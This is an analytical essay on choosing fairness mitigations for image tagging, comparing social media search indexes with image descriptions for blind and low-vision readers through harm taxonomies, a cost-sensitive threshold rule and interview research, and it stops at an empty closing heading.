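# Choosing fairness mitigations for image tagging by its use: social media platforms and image description for blind and low-vision people

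## What image tagging does and how its words can harm people

Image tagging means using words to describe what matters in a picture. Older systems return words or short phrases, called tags, while newer ones write sentences. People encounter the results when they search a photo library for "beach", when a photo service sorts their pictures into groups, and when software reads a description aloud to someone who cannot see the picture. Many pictures show people, so the words often concern a person's gender, race, job, clothes or looks. These words can be wrong or insulting, and they can leave someone out.

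Object recognition, a related task, tries to find every object in an image, and a machine often acts on the result, as when a semi-autonomous car detects an obstacle and avoids it without waiting for the driver. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines image tagging as covering actions, facial expressions and social groups as well as objects, and as aiming for salience instead of completeness. Useful tags for a wedding photograph would leave out the chair legs, because a person is going to read them. Katzman and colleagues think this selection makes tagging morally significant. Each tag conveys a view of what, and who, is important in a picture and which words they deserve, and people who read the tags may come to share that view.

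### One photograph, two uses

Suppose someone posts a photograph of three friends on a tropical beach to a social media platform. The platform runs it through a tagging service such as Amazon Rekognition, which Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells to other companies. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* use a very similar picture as an example, with the tags "Person", "Water", "Sand", "Palm Tree", "Swimwear", "Beach" and "Outdoors". The platform stores the tags with the picture as an index that nobody needs to read in full. A user who searches for "beach" then finds the photograph. AWS (2021) suggested this use for social media platforms, and added that a publisher could use the same tags to place an advertisement for a family beach holiday.

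Each tag comes with a confidence score between 0 and 100, the system's estimate of the probability that the tag is right. In AWS's example, "Water" scores 99 and "Palm Tree" 35. The developer sets a confidence threshold, the score a tag must reach before the system shows it. Rekognition's default is 55, according to AWS's *DetectLabels* reference page, so "Palm Tree" drops out. If the beach has no palm, the threshold has prevented a wrong tag, meaning a false one that the system applies. If there is a palm, the result is a missing tag, meaning a true one that the system withholds. A lower threshold leads to fewer missing tags but more wrong ones. Neither error is likely to do much harm when the tag is "Palm Tree", but AWS says the best threshold depends on the application.

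Now a blind friend comes across the same post. She uses a screen reader, software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) explains that alt text, a written description attached to an online image, lets screen reader users take in what the image conveys. People who post pictures often write none, and Facebook began generating it automatically in 2016. Wu, Pique and Wieland (2016) reported in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Help Blind People ‘See’ Facebook* that screen reader users had previously heard only the name of the person who shared the picture, followed by the word "photo". With the generated text, they might hear "Image may contain three people, smiling, outdoors." Blind and low-vision people, who get little or no information from an image by sight, rely on this description for most of what they learn from the picture. The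 blind friend cannot check it by looking, as a sighted user can when a search for "beach" returns a car park.

The two uses overlap. Blind and low-vision people are on social media too, and Instagram, according to AFB, may generate a description when a post has no alt text. By October 2025, AFB (2025) listed Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and Microsoft Office among the places with automatic alt text, but doubted that it repairs the inequities it is said to address. Besides the person who posts a picture and the person who reads its description, there are the people depicted, here the three friends on the beach, who may never learn which words a system applied to them.

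### From tag lists to sentences

Rekognition is a current product of the older kind. It has thousands of tags arranged in a hierarchy, so a picture tagged "Car" also receives "Vehicle" and "Transportation". Customers can download the whole list. They can also give the service a blocklist of tags to leave out, or name the only tags it may return. A developer who worries about a word can therefore look it up beforehand and switch it off. However, the service can never apply a word that is missing from the list, even if it would fit the picture well.

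A vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, has no such list to inspect. VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, now offers features that such a model makes possible, though Apple does not use the term "vision-language model". In May Apple (2026) announced that VoiceOver would describe photographs, scanned bills and other images in more detail, and would take follow-up questions in the user's own words. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the user selects an image in an app or on a webpage, swipes down to hear the options, and chooses a detailed description or a question. She can also move a finger across the image to find out where each object is. The blind friend could ask what the three people in the beach photograph are wearing.

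A system that gives longer answers must still choose what to include. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture*, reported on a University of Maryland study of Be My AI, which describes images for blind users. The study found that it often gave lengthy answers instead of the specific visual information people needed. Full sentences also allow errors that a list of nouns does not. A model writing sentences can add an admiring or dismissive adjective, or describe the woman in a picture as the wife of the man beside her.

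### Harm to how others see a group

Much of the early work on fairness in machine learning dealt with decisions that deprive people of an opportunity or a resource, such as a job, a loan or a home. Image tags seldom do that. The concern with tagging is mostly representational harm, which is harm to how others see a social group and to its standing in society. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, illustrate the difference with a borrower whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but still approves for a loan. The borrower loses no resource, but the label may still do harm, particularly if it is mistaken and leads the borrower to think badly of themselves.

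That example concerns one person's state of mind, but Katzman and colleagues see representational harm as harm to the standing of a whole group. It therefore affects every member, including those who never see the tag. They say tagging does this harm when it helps to reproduce a social hierarchy that casts some groups as inferior. Chien and Danks object that most definitions in the literature cover only how people behave towards a group and leave out what people think and feel. They add that these definitions do not clearly distinguish outputs that cause inequality from outputs that only reflect it. The objection has some force here, since nobody can identify a reader whose opinion of women changed because of one tag.

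In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer for systems that generate language. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as things a system does with words, and harm as the effect of those words. A developer can therefore look for the behaviour in a system's output without first proving the effect. But Corvi and colleagues also hold that an output entrenches a harmful hierarchy as soon as the system produces it. This follows from how they define entrenchment, and it doesn't show how much any given description changes what readers believe.

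For image tagging Katzman and colleagues distinguish four types of representational harm, without claiming that the list is complete.

Reification means treating a social group as natural, fixed and readable from appearance. Tagging every person in an image as either "man" or "woman" reifies gender, because it assumes that gender is visible and that there are only two genders. This is true even if everyone pictured would accept their tag.

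Stereotyping spreads over-generalised beliefs about a group. For example, some systems have systematically tagged pictures of female doctors as "nurse". This can happen even when a system has no gender tags, because it can learn to associate nurses with a visible feature common among women, such as long hair, and then tag long-haired doctors as nurses. A system with gender tags can also choose a person's gender tag based on the activity shown.

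A tag demeans people when it suggests that members of their group are less worthy of respect. A racial slur is demeaning on any picture. Other tags demean only in combination with what the picture shows, as when Google Photos applied "gorillas" to a picture of Black people. The word "costume" is harmless on a picture of a carnival, but it trivialises a tradition when applied to a religious group's wedding clothes. Corvi and colleagues also count praise for a group's bravery in the face of adversity as demeaning, because it reduces people to one flattering trait. A model that writes whole sentences risks making such a remark about a man with a white cane.

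Erasure is the failure to recognise a social group, or the objects and activities associated with it. A system that does not apply the tag "person" to people wearing hijabs erases Muslims. The harm comes from a missing tag, which may have scored too low or may not be in the system's list of tags. A system whose list has tags for Christian objects but not "menorah" cannot apply that tag, however accurate it is.

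Katzman and colleagues distinguish these four harms from another, which is denying people the ability to identify themselves. A system does this when it assigns someone a gender or race without their knowledge or consent, taking away part of their say over who they are. Katzman and colleagues class this as a harm to individuals, whereas the definitions that Chien and Danks surveyed often count it as representational. The two views overlap, because Katzman and colleagues accept that a pattern of such impositions can produce all four group harms. For instance, a system with only two gender tags misdescribes each non-binary person it tags and erases non-binary people as a group. Tags can also cause harm beyond representation, whether or not they are accurate, because they make people more visible, which Katzman and colleagues warn can expose them to surveillance, violence or the loss of a job.

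### True tags that stereotype

Harmful tags are not always wrong, so a more accurate system will not always prevent the harm. The best evidence for this is in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020), which tested Google Cloud Vision, a commercial tagging service, on the official portraits of members of the 115th US Congress. The portraits make a good test because everyone in them has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera. Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard received the tags "smiling", "television presenter" and "black hair", while Senator Steve Daines received "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson". Across all the portraits, with age, race and party held constant, women got an average of 5.3 tags for physical traits and 3 for occupations, while men got 1.8 for physical traits and 4.7 for occupations.

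Some of these tags were poor descriptions; "television presenter" is an odd term for a member of Congress. But the service was not, on the whole, inaccurate. Schwemmer and colleagues paid people to check its tags on 9,250 pictures that members of Congress had posted on Twitter, and the checkers generally agreed with them. That test covered only tags with a confidence of at least 75%, and it used the tweeted pictures, so it cannot vouch for every tag on the portraits. For hair, the portraits themselves are enough. Women were about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, yet "hairstyle" went to more than half of the women and to hardly any men. The figures for smiling are just as lopsided. The service applied the tag "smile" to more than 90% of the congresswomen and to fewer than 25% of the congressmen, while a count by hand found 91% of the women and 86% of the men smiling. (Schwemmer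 and colleagues add that people disagree about what counts as a smile, and advise against using the tag at all.)

Individually, the women's tags for hair and smiles are mostly true. The errors are the tags that the service withheld from men, and the stereotype is the difference between the two sets of tags. The service also missed women more often than men. In the tweeted pictures, it detected 45.3% of the men whom human checkers saw but only 25.8% of the women, so it both left out and stereotyped women. Schwemmer and colleagues found similar gender bias in Amazon's and Microsoft's services. All three companies have had years to change their services since then, and Google removed its gender tags in 2020, so these results are weak evidence of what the products do today.

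Developers need different fixes for false tags and for true tags that stereotype. A higher confidence threshold can screen out doubtful tags, but it does nothing about an accurate tag such as "black hair" on a woman with black hair. To address that, a developer has to change which tags the system selects, either by leaving out tags about appearance or by including them for everyone.

Accurate tags can also erase what matters about the people in an image. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a picture of women suffragists marching, tagged "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are correct but miss why the women were there. A developer can remove the tag "woman" from the system to avoid applying it to someone who is not a woman. But then a user searching for the march and a blind reader who relies on the tags still have only "people", "walking" and "street". If the developer keeps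 the tag, the system will sometimes apply it to a person it does not fit. Since a remedy for one harm can cause another, a designer has to choose which error to accept, and for whom.

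## Which error is worse, and how the use can decide it

### When one remedy causes another harm

The conflict over "woman" arises for every tag that assigns people to groups, and Katzman and colleagues see arguments on both sides. Leaving out such tags makes the people in the pictures harder to find for anyone who wishes them ill. But naming a group can help people recognize an injustice it has suffered, as it would for the suffragists, and naming a group that usually goes unmentioned, such as men, can draw attention to its privilege. Tags for objects raise the same problem. If a developer removes "menorah" because the system might apply it to other candlesticks, a Jewish family's photographs of their menorah will be tagged "candle holder" instead.

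Stereotyping also has an obvious remedy, which is to make the tags of different groups more alike. For example, a developer could require the system to apply "hairstyle" about equally often to congressmen and congresswomen. But this approach can cause errors when the groups' lives differ. Suppose a photo archive from the 1910s has more pictures of women protesting than of men. A system that had to apply "protest" equally often to both would leave the tag off some pictures of suffragists' marches, or put it on pictures of men doing something else. Katzman and colleagues warn that forcing equality in this way can itself be a form of erasure, because it denies that belonging to a group affects what people go through.

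Some pictures are themselves harmful, such as pornography that demeans women, and a platform would rather remove them than tag them. It usually finds them with another computer vision system, which makes errors of its own. When the blogging platform Tumblr banned adult content in 2018, it also removed posts from queer and sex-positive communities. New York City's Commission on Human Rights investigated and claimed that the ban had disproportionately affected LGBTQ+ users. The commission made no formal legal complaint, according to Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement*, so no court ruled on the claim. In the settlement, Tumblr agreed to let an expert check its moderation algorithms for bias and to re-examine about 3,000 takedowns that users had successfully appealed. It had already replaced the algorithm that classified adult content.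 Four years after announcing the ban, Tumblr allowed nudity again on posts with a suitable label, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

More accurate classifiers would ease some of these conflicts more than others. Tumblr would have avoided most of its trouble with a classifier that never mistook a queer user's post for pornography. But greater accuracy would not settle the conflict over "woman", because even a correct gender tag reifies gender. A developer needs a reason to prefer one harm to the other to decide about that tag.

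### The argument from use

Katzman and colleagues look for that reason in the system's purpose. Their claim is cautious: in many cases, the intended use "can (at least partially) determine the appropriateness of different mitigations". They illustrate it with two developers. One is building a tagging system for a social media platform, and might remove certain tags to avoid stereotyping or demeaning people. The other is building for blind and low-vision users, and might decide that erasing groups is worse than sometimes applying a wrong tag. Katzman and colleagues do not spell out the steps between the claim and the examples, but the argument seems to need four premises:

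1. A developer cannot avoid both errors, since removing a tag that is sometimes false also removes it where it is true.
2. How much harm each error does depends on the circumstances in which people come across the tag.
3. The intended use tells the developer enough about those circumstances in advance.
4. The developer should choose the mitigation that does less harm overall.

The conflicts above are good evidence that a developer cannot avoid both errors. As for the circumstances, four of them seem to matter most.

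| | Search on a social media platform | Description for a blind or low-vision reader |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the tag | Software; users see only the search results | The reader, who hears it as part of the description |
| Whether they can see the picture | Yes | No, or only in part |
| Who is depicted | Anyone whose picture a user posts | The same people |
| Who can correct an error | Users, who can see that a result is wrong | The reader, but only by indirect checks |

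Both uses can harm the people in the picture. If the system calls a non-binary person "woman", it misdescribes them whether the word is stored in an index or read aloud. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) lists both the people in a picture and the people who receive the caption as those it can harm, but measures only harm to the people in the picture. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) adds the person who posted the picture, who may feel that automatic alt text interferes with their own creation. Designing the service for blind people changes how a caption affects the reader, but the people in the picture and the person who posted it are no less vulnerable.

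The uses differ much more in who can correct an error. A blind reader cannot check a description by looking at the image. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) lists other ways people find mistakes: using another sense, retaking the photograph from a different angle, running it through several apps, or asking a sighted person when accuracy really matters. Most of these work for a tin in the reader's own kitchen, but they work less well for a friend's beach photograph, because she cannot retake it or touch what it shows.

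Blind and low-vision people can miss many errors even when they are holding the object. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which blind and low-vision participants used a prototype to identify food such as canned goods and bags of chips. They caught only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts, possibly because the products had similar shapes and sizes.

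Newer tools make fewer errors in their descriptions, but people also trust them more. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, and collected 551 diary entries over two weeks. The app's initial descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, against 1.96 for an older captioning model in the team's previous study. Participants rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. When they asked for something more specific, 22.2% of the answers were wrong, often in ways that are hard to notice, such as confusing a 100 mg dose with a 200 mg one. These questions covered everything from recipes to medicine labels, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model gets a person's gender wrong. The study does suggest that people who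 trust an accurate description may also trust a wrong answer that follows it.

### Why dependence on words cuts both ways

A blind reader loses more than a sighted one from both missing and wrong tags, so choosing which error to avoid is not straightforward. She can't see the picture to make up for a missing tag, and she will probably believe a wrong one. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reviews research finding that some blind users think AI tools are more reliable than they are.

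Facebook's developers thought inaccurate tags were unusually harmful in alt text, since one could lead a blind user to make an inappropriate comment on someone's photograph. Hanley and colleagues report this reasoning in their study of Facebook's alt text, from which the company had left out gender. Katzman and colleagues cite that study to support their second example, a developer who decides that erasure is worse. For gender, though, Facebook decided that wrong tags were worse.

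The two errors also differ in how easily people notice them. A blind reader who hears "three people" knows that the description has not told her who they are, and with a newer tool she can ask. If she hears "two men and a woman", she has no reason to ask, even if that is wrong. Search users, by contrast, see wrong results but not the pictures that the search failed to find. On this point, wrong tags look worse for blind readers and missing tags look worse for everyone else, which is the reverse of what the argument depends on.

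So the argument holds only if the harm of a missing tag rises more than the harm of a wrong one when the same picture goes from a search index to a screen reader. The fact that blind people depend on the words isn't enough to show this, but it may well be true for many tags. Much of the harm of a wrong tag falls on the person depicted and is about the same in both uses, so only the harm to the reader grows. A missing tag mostly harms the reader, and that harm grows from very little to a good deal. How large it becomes depends on what blind and low-vision people want to know.

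### A rule for showing a tag

Algebra makes "rise more" precise. Let *p* be the chance that a tag is true of the person in the picture, *w* the harm of showing a false tag, *e* the harm of withholding a true one, and *m* the harm of showing a true one, such as unwanted exposure. Withholding a false tag does no harm.

Showing the tag costs *m* if it is true and *w* if it is false, which averages out at *pm* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Withholding it costs *e* if it is true and nothing otherwise, an average of *pe*. The developer should show the tag when showing it costs less:

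*pm* + (1 − *p*)*w* < *pe*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *w* < *p*(*w* + *e* − *m*), and so

*p* > *w* / (*w* + *e* − *m*)

This threshold applies when *e* is greater than *m*. If *e* is no greater than *m*, withholding the tag is at least as good as showing it when the tag is true, and better when the tag is false. The developer should then remove the tag, however accurate the system is.

The calculation is an example of cost-sensitive classification, the study of how to choose between labels when some mistakes are worse than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the same formula for the threshold in any choice between two labels. It implies that acting as if something were false can be right even when it is probably true. In Elkan's example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. A developer may likewise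 withhold the label "woman" from a person who is most likely a woman.

Elkan would call it unreasonable for *m* to exceed *e*, because in most problems a right answer does less harm than a wrong one. Tags for people are an exception. A true tag can expose someone to surveillance or violence, or describe a senator only by her hair, and in those cases it may be better to leave the tag out.

Three cases show how the rule works. The costs in them are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

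| Case | *w* | *e* | *m* | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman" in a platform's search index | 10 | 1 | 2 | None | Remove the tag |
| "Woman" in a description for a screen reader | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 | Show it when *p* is above 0.67 |
| A tag that is demeaning when wrong, such as "gorilla" | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | Show it only when almost certain |

On the platform, a missing tag does little harm, because users can see the pictures and search for something else. A true tag does slightly more, because an index lets anyone call up pictures of women in bulk. Even a perfect system should therefore drop the tag. A blind reader has no such alternative, so *e* rises to 6, while *m* falls to 1 because the description reaches one reader at a time. For "gorilla", a wrong tag does so much harm that the threshold is close to certainty.

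With these numbers, the two uses call for different treatment of the same tag, as Katzman and colleagues suggest, but other, equally plausible numbers do not give that result. If search matters more than the table assumes, so that *e* on the platform is 4, the threshold there becomes 10/12, or 0.83, and the tag is restored. If a blind reader's inability to spot an error also raises *w* for the screen reader from 10 to 25, the threshold there becomes 25/30, also 0.83, and the use no longer affects the decision. The thresholds are equal because the screen reader's *w* and *e* − *m* are both 2.5 times the platform's. The threshold is lower in the description than in the index only if *e* − *m* rises by a larger proportion than *w*.

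The threshold depends only on the ratio of *w* to *e* − *m*, so doubling every cost leaves it unchanged. The ratio can also be calculated from a known threshold. Hanley and colleagues report Facebook thresholds of about 80% for most tags and up to 98% for a few sensitive ones, which imply that *w* is about 4 times (*e* − *m*) for most tags and up to 49 times for the sensitive ones.

The costs also need a common baseline, and Elkan warns that it is easy to use different baselines for different costs. In the screen-reader case, *e* already includes what the reader loses by not learning something true. If the developer also counts her gain of 6 in *m*, as a benefit of showing the tag, the same benefit is counted twice. *m* then becomes −5, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.48, and the system will show some tags that are more likely false than true.

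### A third option

Besides showing or withholding a tag, a system can decline to decide. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a system with this option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two labels. If an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of *c*, the system should pick a label when its probability is above 1 − *c*, pick the other label when that probability is below *c*, and decline in between. With *c* at 0.2, it declines when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8.

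In medicine, a doctor can take the cases that a system doesn't classify. No one is available to do this for a friend's beach photograph, but the system can switch from identity language to appearance language. Identity language assigns a person to a group, as "woman" does. Appearance language gives visible details, such as "long hair" or "a red swimsuit", and lets the reader decide what to conclude from them, if anything.

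Suppose appearance language has a harm score of 2 in the screen-reader case, whatever the person's gender, because the reader learns less than she would like and may guess wrong. Showing "woman" has an expected harm of *p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 9*p*, which is less than 2 only when *p* is above 0.89. Saying nothing has an expected harm of 6*p*, which is less than 2 only when *p* is below 0.33. Between those two values, appearance language has the lowest expected harm. A person with a *p* of 0.75, whom the earlier rule would have labeled "woman", is now described as "person with long hair".

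The identity tag is now the best choice in fewer cases because appearance language is a better option when the tag is doubtful, not because the tag has become more harmful. If the flat penalty for appearance language were 4 or more, it would never win, since either the tag or silence would do at least as well at every value of *p*. The actual penalty depends on how well appearance language works as description. A reader who hears only "person" and "red nail polish", an example from Hanley and colleagues, may give the nail polish too much importance.

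### Errors that fall on a few people

The rule minimises average harm, but an average doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Suppose a system applies gender tags to 1,000 people and is right for 95% of a group of 900 and 70% of the other 100. It makes 45 errors in the larger group and 30 in the smaller, so 40% of the errors fall on 10% of the people.

The system is right 92.5% of the time overall, above the 89% needed for identity tags to beat appearance language. A developer who looks only at that figure would use identity tags for everyone. But with the error weights from the screen-reader case, the average harm from the tags is 1.45 per person in the larger group and 3.70 in the smaller, against 2 for appearance language, so the smaller group would be better off without the tags. To treat that group differently, the system would have to infer from pictures who belongs to it, which is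 the kind of sorting that made people worry about gender tags.

Raising the confidence threshold for everyone can widen the accuracy gap between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five datasets and then withheld the answers in which the models had the least confidence. On one dataset, CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs, the task was to recognise hair colour. Hair colour and gender are correlated in those photographs, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but on CelebA accuracy fell for the group on which the model had been least accurate from the start. The model was often wrong with high confidence about people who did not fit the shortcut, so the higher threshold removed correct, low-confidence answers about them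 and kept the confident mistakes.

CelebA was the extreme case. On three of the other datasets, accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the last, which consists of pairs of sentences, accuracy rose for every group, but unequally. When the model declined to answer half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst.

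Jones and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they trained models to do about equally well for every group before applying a threshold, a higher threshold helped all the groups. This training requires someone to label the groups in the training data, so a developer who removes gender tags to avoid sorting people would still have to sort the people in the training pictures.

### What the score means

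The rule also assumes that *p* is a real probability, which requires the system to be calibrated. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so nine in ten of the tags it scores at 0.9 are true. If only six in ten were true, a developer with a threshold of 0.67 would still show these tags, at an average cost of 4.6, when withholding them would cost 3.6.

Poor calibration is an old problem. Elkan describes a common type of classifier that usually ranks examples in the right order but tends to give estimates that are too extreme. He recommends finding the working threshold by experiment instead of trusting the scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For image tagging, that would mean one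 threshold for "woman" and another for "beach", each tested on pictures that people have checked. Such tests are practical for a threshold of 0.67, but at 0.999 a developer would need about 10,000 checked pictures to expect even ten errors.

A score can be calibrated on average and still mislead. In the example with 1,000 people, a system that gave everyone a score of 0.925 would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the score would be too low for the larger group and far too high for the smaller one.

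A perfect accuracy score would settle only part of the question. Hanley and colleagues separate doubts about a model's accuracy from doubts about the category itself and about whether a feature is worth mentioning. The category is the problem with "woman", because a picture does not contain the facts that would make the tag true or false. Testing the system against people's guesses measures only how well it predicts those guesses. A model can recognise wheelchairs reliably, and people agree on what they are, but mentioning one may be essential in one picture and intrusive in the next. The harm of leaving out the tag therefore varies between pictures within a single use, and one threshold for each use can reflect only the average harm. This variation is one good reason for Katzman and colleagues' qualifier "at least partially".

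### Adding up harms to different people

A more basic objection is that the rule adds the two harms as if one person bore both, when the harm of a wrong tag falls largely on the depicted person and the harm of a missing one largely on the reader. A patient who accepts a risk of side effects for the chance of a cure is weighing a risk and a benefit to herself, but the friend on the beach takes a risk so that someone else can benefit. John Rawls made a similar complaint about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of good minus bad.

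The objection is stronger when many people are affected. In the platform case, *e* was 1. Suppose instead that 1,000 users each lose 0.01 when the tag is missing, an inconvenience too small for any of them to mention. Together they lose 10, the threshold becomes 10/18, or 0.56, and under the rule the platform should restore a tag that can seriously wrong the people it misdescribes. The third case is worse, because at a threshold of 0.999 the rule rates removing "gorilla" and showing it a million times as almost equally good, even if 1,000 of those pictures are of Black people.

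One reply is that a developer has to trade these harms off somehow. Showing the tag favours readers, removing it favours the people it would misdescribe, and any threshold in between implies a relative weight for each harm. This is a good reason to state the weights openly, so that others can dispute them, but it doesn't show that adding up the weighted harms is the right way to decide.

Another reply is that the people who hear the descriptions are often also the people described. Hanley and colleagues point out that Facebook's users both post pictures and look at them. A blind user hears descriptions of her friends' photographs and also appears in some of them, so over the years she may gain more from hearing descriptions than she loses from being described. This reply works for people the system usually describes correctly, but a non-binary user whom it misdescribes in every picture bears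 far more than a fair share of the risk.

The developer can also compare individual complaints instead of totals. In the screen-reader case, suppose that *w* and *m* fall entirely on the depicted person and *e* on the reader. If the system shows the tag, the depicted person can expect a harm of 10 − 9*p*. If it does not, the reader can expect a harm of 6*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.67, the same threshold as before, so comparing complaints gives the same rule here as comparing totals. In the platform case with 1,000 users, each user's complaint is 0.01 and the depicted person's is at least 2 at any level of accuracy, so the developer would leave the tag out. On this view, both of Katzman and colleagues' examples get the answers they suggest, and the platform answer is firmer than under the original rule. These results depend on discounting harms by their probability. Someone who thinks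 a misdescribed person has a complaint of the full 10, however unlikely the error was, would remove the tag from the description too.

A developer who is willing to add up harms across people can still set a limit, such as refusing to use any tag that is wrong for more than 10% of any group. The gender tags in the example with 1,000 people would fail that test because they are wrong for 30% of the smaller group. Using appearance language for everyone would reduce the harm connected with that group from 370 to 200 but raise the total from 1,675 to 2,000. The larger group and its readers would bear the added harm, and the developer would have to be able to justify that to them.

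## What blind and low-vision people want to be told about people in pictures

A missing tag does little harm to a blind reader who already knows what it would have told her, or doesn't care. If a friend posts a beach photograph and she hears "three people, smiling, outdoors", she probably knows whether the friend is a man or a woman, and names would tell her more than any tag. When the picture shows strangers, a missing tag may deprive her of something she needs. Blind and low-vision people can best judge how much they lose, and researchers have asked them in interviews, diaries and surveys.

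### Readers whom descriptions often get wrong

The most detailed answers about race, gender and disability come from *It's Complicated*, for which Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 people who used screen readers for most computer tasks. Seventeen were people of colour, eleven were transgender, non-binary or agender, and three were both. The participants depended on image descriptions and also belonged to groups that AI misidentifies more often than others. They could therefore weigh a missing tag against a wrong one as things that happen to them, whereas anyone applying the threshold rule has to add up harms that fall on different people.

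Cynthia Bennett, who is blind, recruited the participants through her own connections in the blind community, mainly by approaching leaders of activist groups for blind people of colour and blind LGBTQ+ people. This helped her win the trust of participants, some of whom had told only some of the people they knew about their gender. But Bennett and colleagues say the participants were more open about race, gender and disability than a random sample would be, and possibly knew more about AI bias. Many also campaigned for image descriptions. The study's numbers therefore show how 25 unusually engaged people divided, and are weak evidence about blind people in general. The participants' reasons are more useful, because they can be judged on their merits regardless of how many people share them.

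Nineteen participants knew that others had misrepresented them, and thirteen said it had hurt them significantly. Nine of the thirteen were transgender, non-binary or agender, while four of the seventeen people of colour reported such harm. One of the nine had put a lot of effort into teaching people to write image descriptions, then found people using descriptions to misgender them. The groups are small, but the difference is a reason not to assume that wrong gender tags and wrong race tags do equal harm.

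### When appearance matters

Eleven participants often wondered what other people looked like, and ten of them generally felt embarrassed to ask. Across all participants, Bennett and colleagues found four situations where this information was particularly important.

| Situation | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity is the topic of conversation | 19 | A Black DeafBlind man disagreed with an activist online, and she told him he was behaving like a typical man. He had not known she was a woman. |
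| Learning who is represented in the media | 13 | A woman with wavy, frizzy hair distrusts hair products aimed at people whose hair is not like hers. |
| Reading a room and finding people like oneself | 12 | An Indian woman found out late that a colleague was Black, and regretted not having talked to her earlier about their experiences at work. |
| Looking for particular perspectives | 10 | A woman who wanted to buy from a Black-owned business had to search blogs and websites to find out who the owner was. |

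The paper is inconsistent about two of the figures, but they differ by only one person, which doesn't affect any conclusions. Its list gives 13 participants for the media and 12 for reading a room, the figures used here, but the paragraphs that follow reverse them.

The losses in these examples include a quarrel and a good deal of wasted time. Several participants stayed out of online discussions of race or gender because they feared misjudging whom they were talking to. Better image tags would have prevented only some of this. The Indian participant learned about her colleague from a remark in conversation, not a picture, and a photograph of a product does not show who owns the company that makes it. In many of these cases, the participants wanted to know who somebody was, and a line of text written by that person would have helped them more than a tag.

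The participants' own posts suggest that a tag matters less when viewers already know the person. Twenty-two participants posted photographs at least once a month, and 21 of those wrote descriptions. Nearly all described what they were doing and wearing, and 17 mentioned things such as a white cane or a guide dog. Only three regularly gave their race, gender and disabilities, though not every time. The other 19 mostly assumed that their friends knew what they looked like. When Bennett and colleagues asked them what would change their minds, 11 said they would consider describing their appearance in a public post, and 16 said they would if they were speaking about their identity.

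The participants wanted to know about others much more often than they shared details about themselves, but they were describing themselves to friends and were curious about strangers. A missing tag therefore does the most harm in pictures of people the reader has never met. Some of those people are authors, actors or politicians who have said publicly how they identify, so if the system has their names, it can use their own words. But a tag is most useful for an unknown person in a public photograph, and there the system has only the picture to base it on.

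### The same photograph in seven settings

Where a picture appears also affects what readers want to know about it. Abigale Stangl and colleagues interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people for the 2020 paper *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* The title comes from a participant's joke about Facebook's lists of tags. Told that an image might contain a person, shoes and a tree, the participant wondered whether the person was wearing anything else. The joke illustrates how readers draw conclusions from what an accurate description leaves out.

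Microsoft Research, which took part in the study, published a table of what participants wanted to know in seven settings: news, social networks, online shops, employers' websites, dating sites, office software and electronic publications. In all seven, they wanted to know whether people were present and to be given any text in the picture. They wanted gender and race in five settings each, names and facial expressions in four, and hair colour, eye colour and tattoos in only one. Readers might want to know about the place when a photograph of a person appears in a news story, but they might want much more about the person's looks, including race, perceived gender and attractiveness, when the same photograph appears on a dating site or a social network. One participant wanted to know the race and gender of a company's board members, to judge whether it valued a diverse workplace.

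The table includes a detail if at least one participant thought it important, so it doesn't show how common each preference was. Participants disagreed about race. According to Bennett and colleagues' summary of the paper, some wanted to know a person's race when the image concerned social justice, others always wanted to know it as part of basic access, and others doubted that a describer could judge it at all.

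Stangl's interviews support Katzman and colleagues' idea that use should guide the choice, but they also show that "description for blind people" is too broad a category to decide much. Leaving out "woman" does a different harm on a dating site than in a spreadsheet, even for the same person using the same screen reader. Social networks are one of the seven settings, so Katzman and colleagues' two developers may be dealing with the same photograph on the same page. Knowing the website is not always enough either. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a follow-up study in which readers' wishes also depended on what they were trying to do. Someone looking through a friend's holiday pictures on Facebook may want different details from someone checking whether a profile there is genuine.

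### The case for equal access

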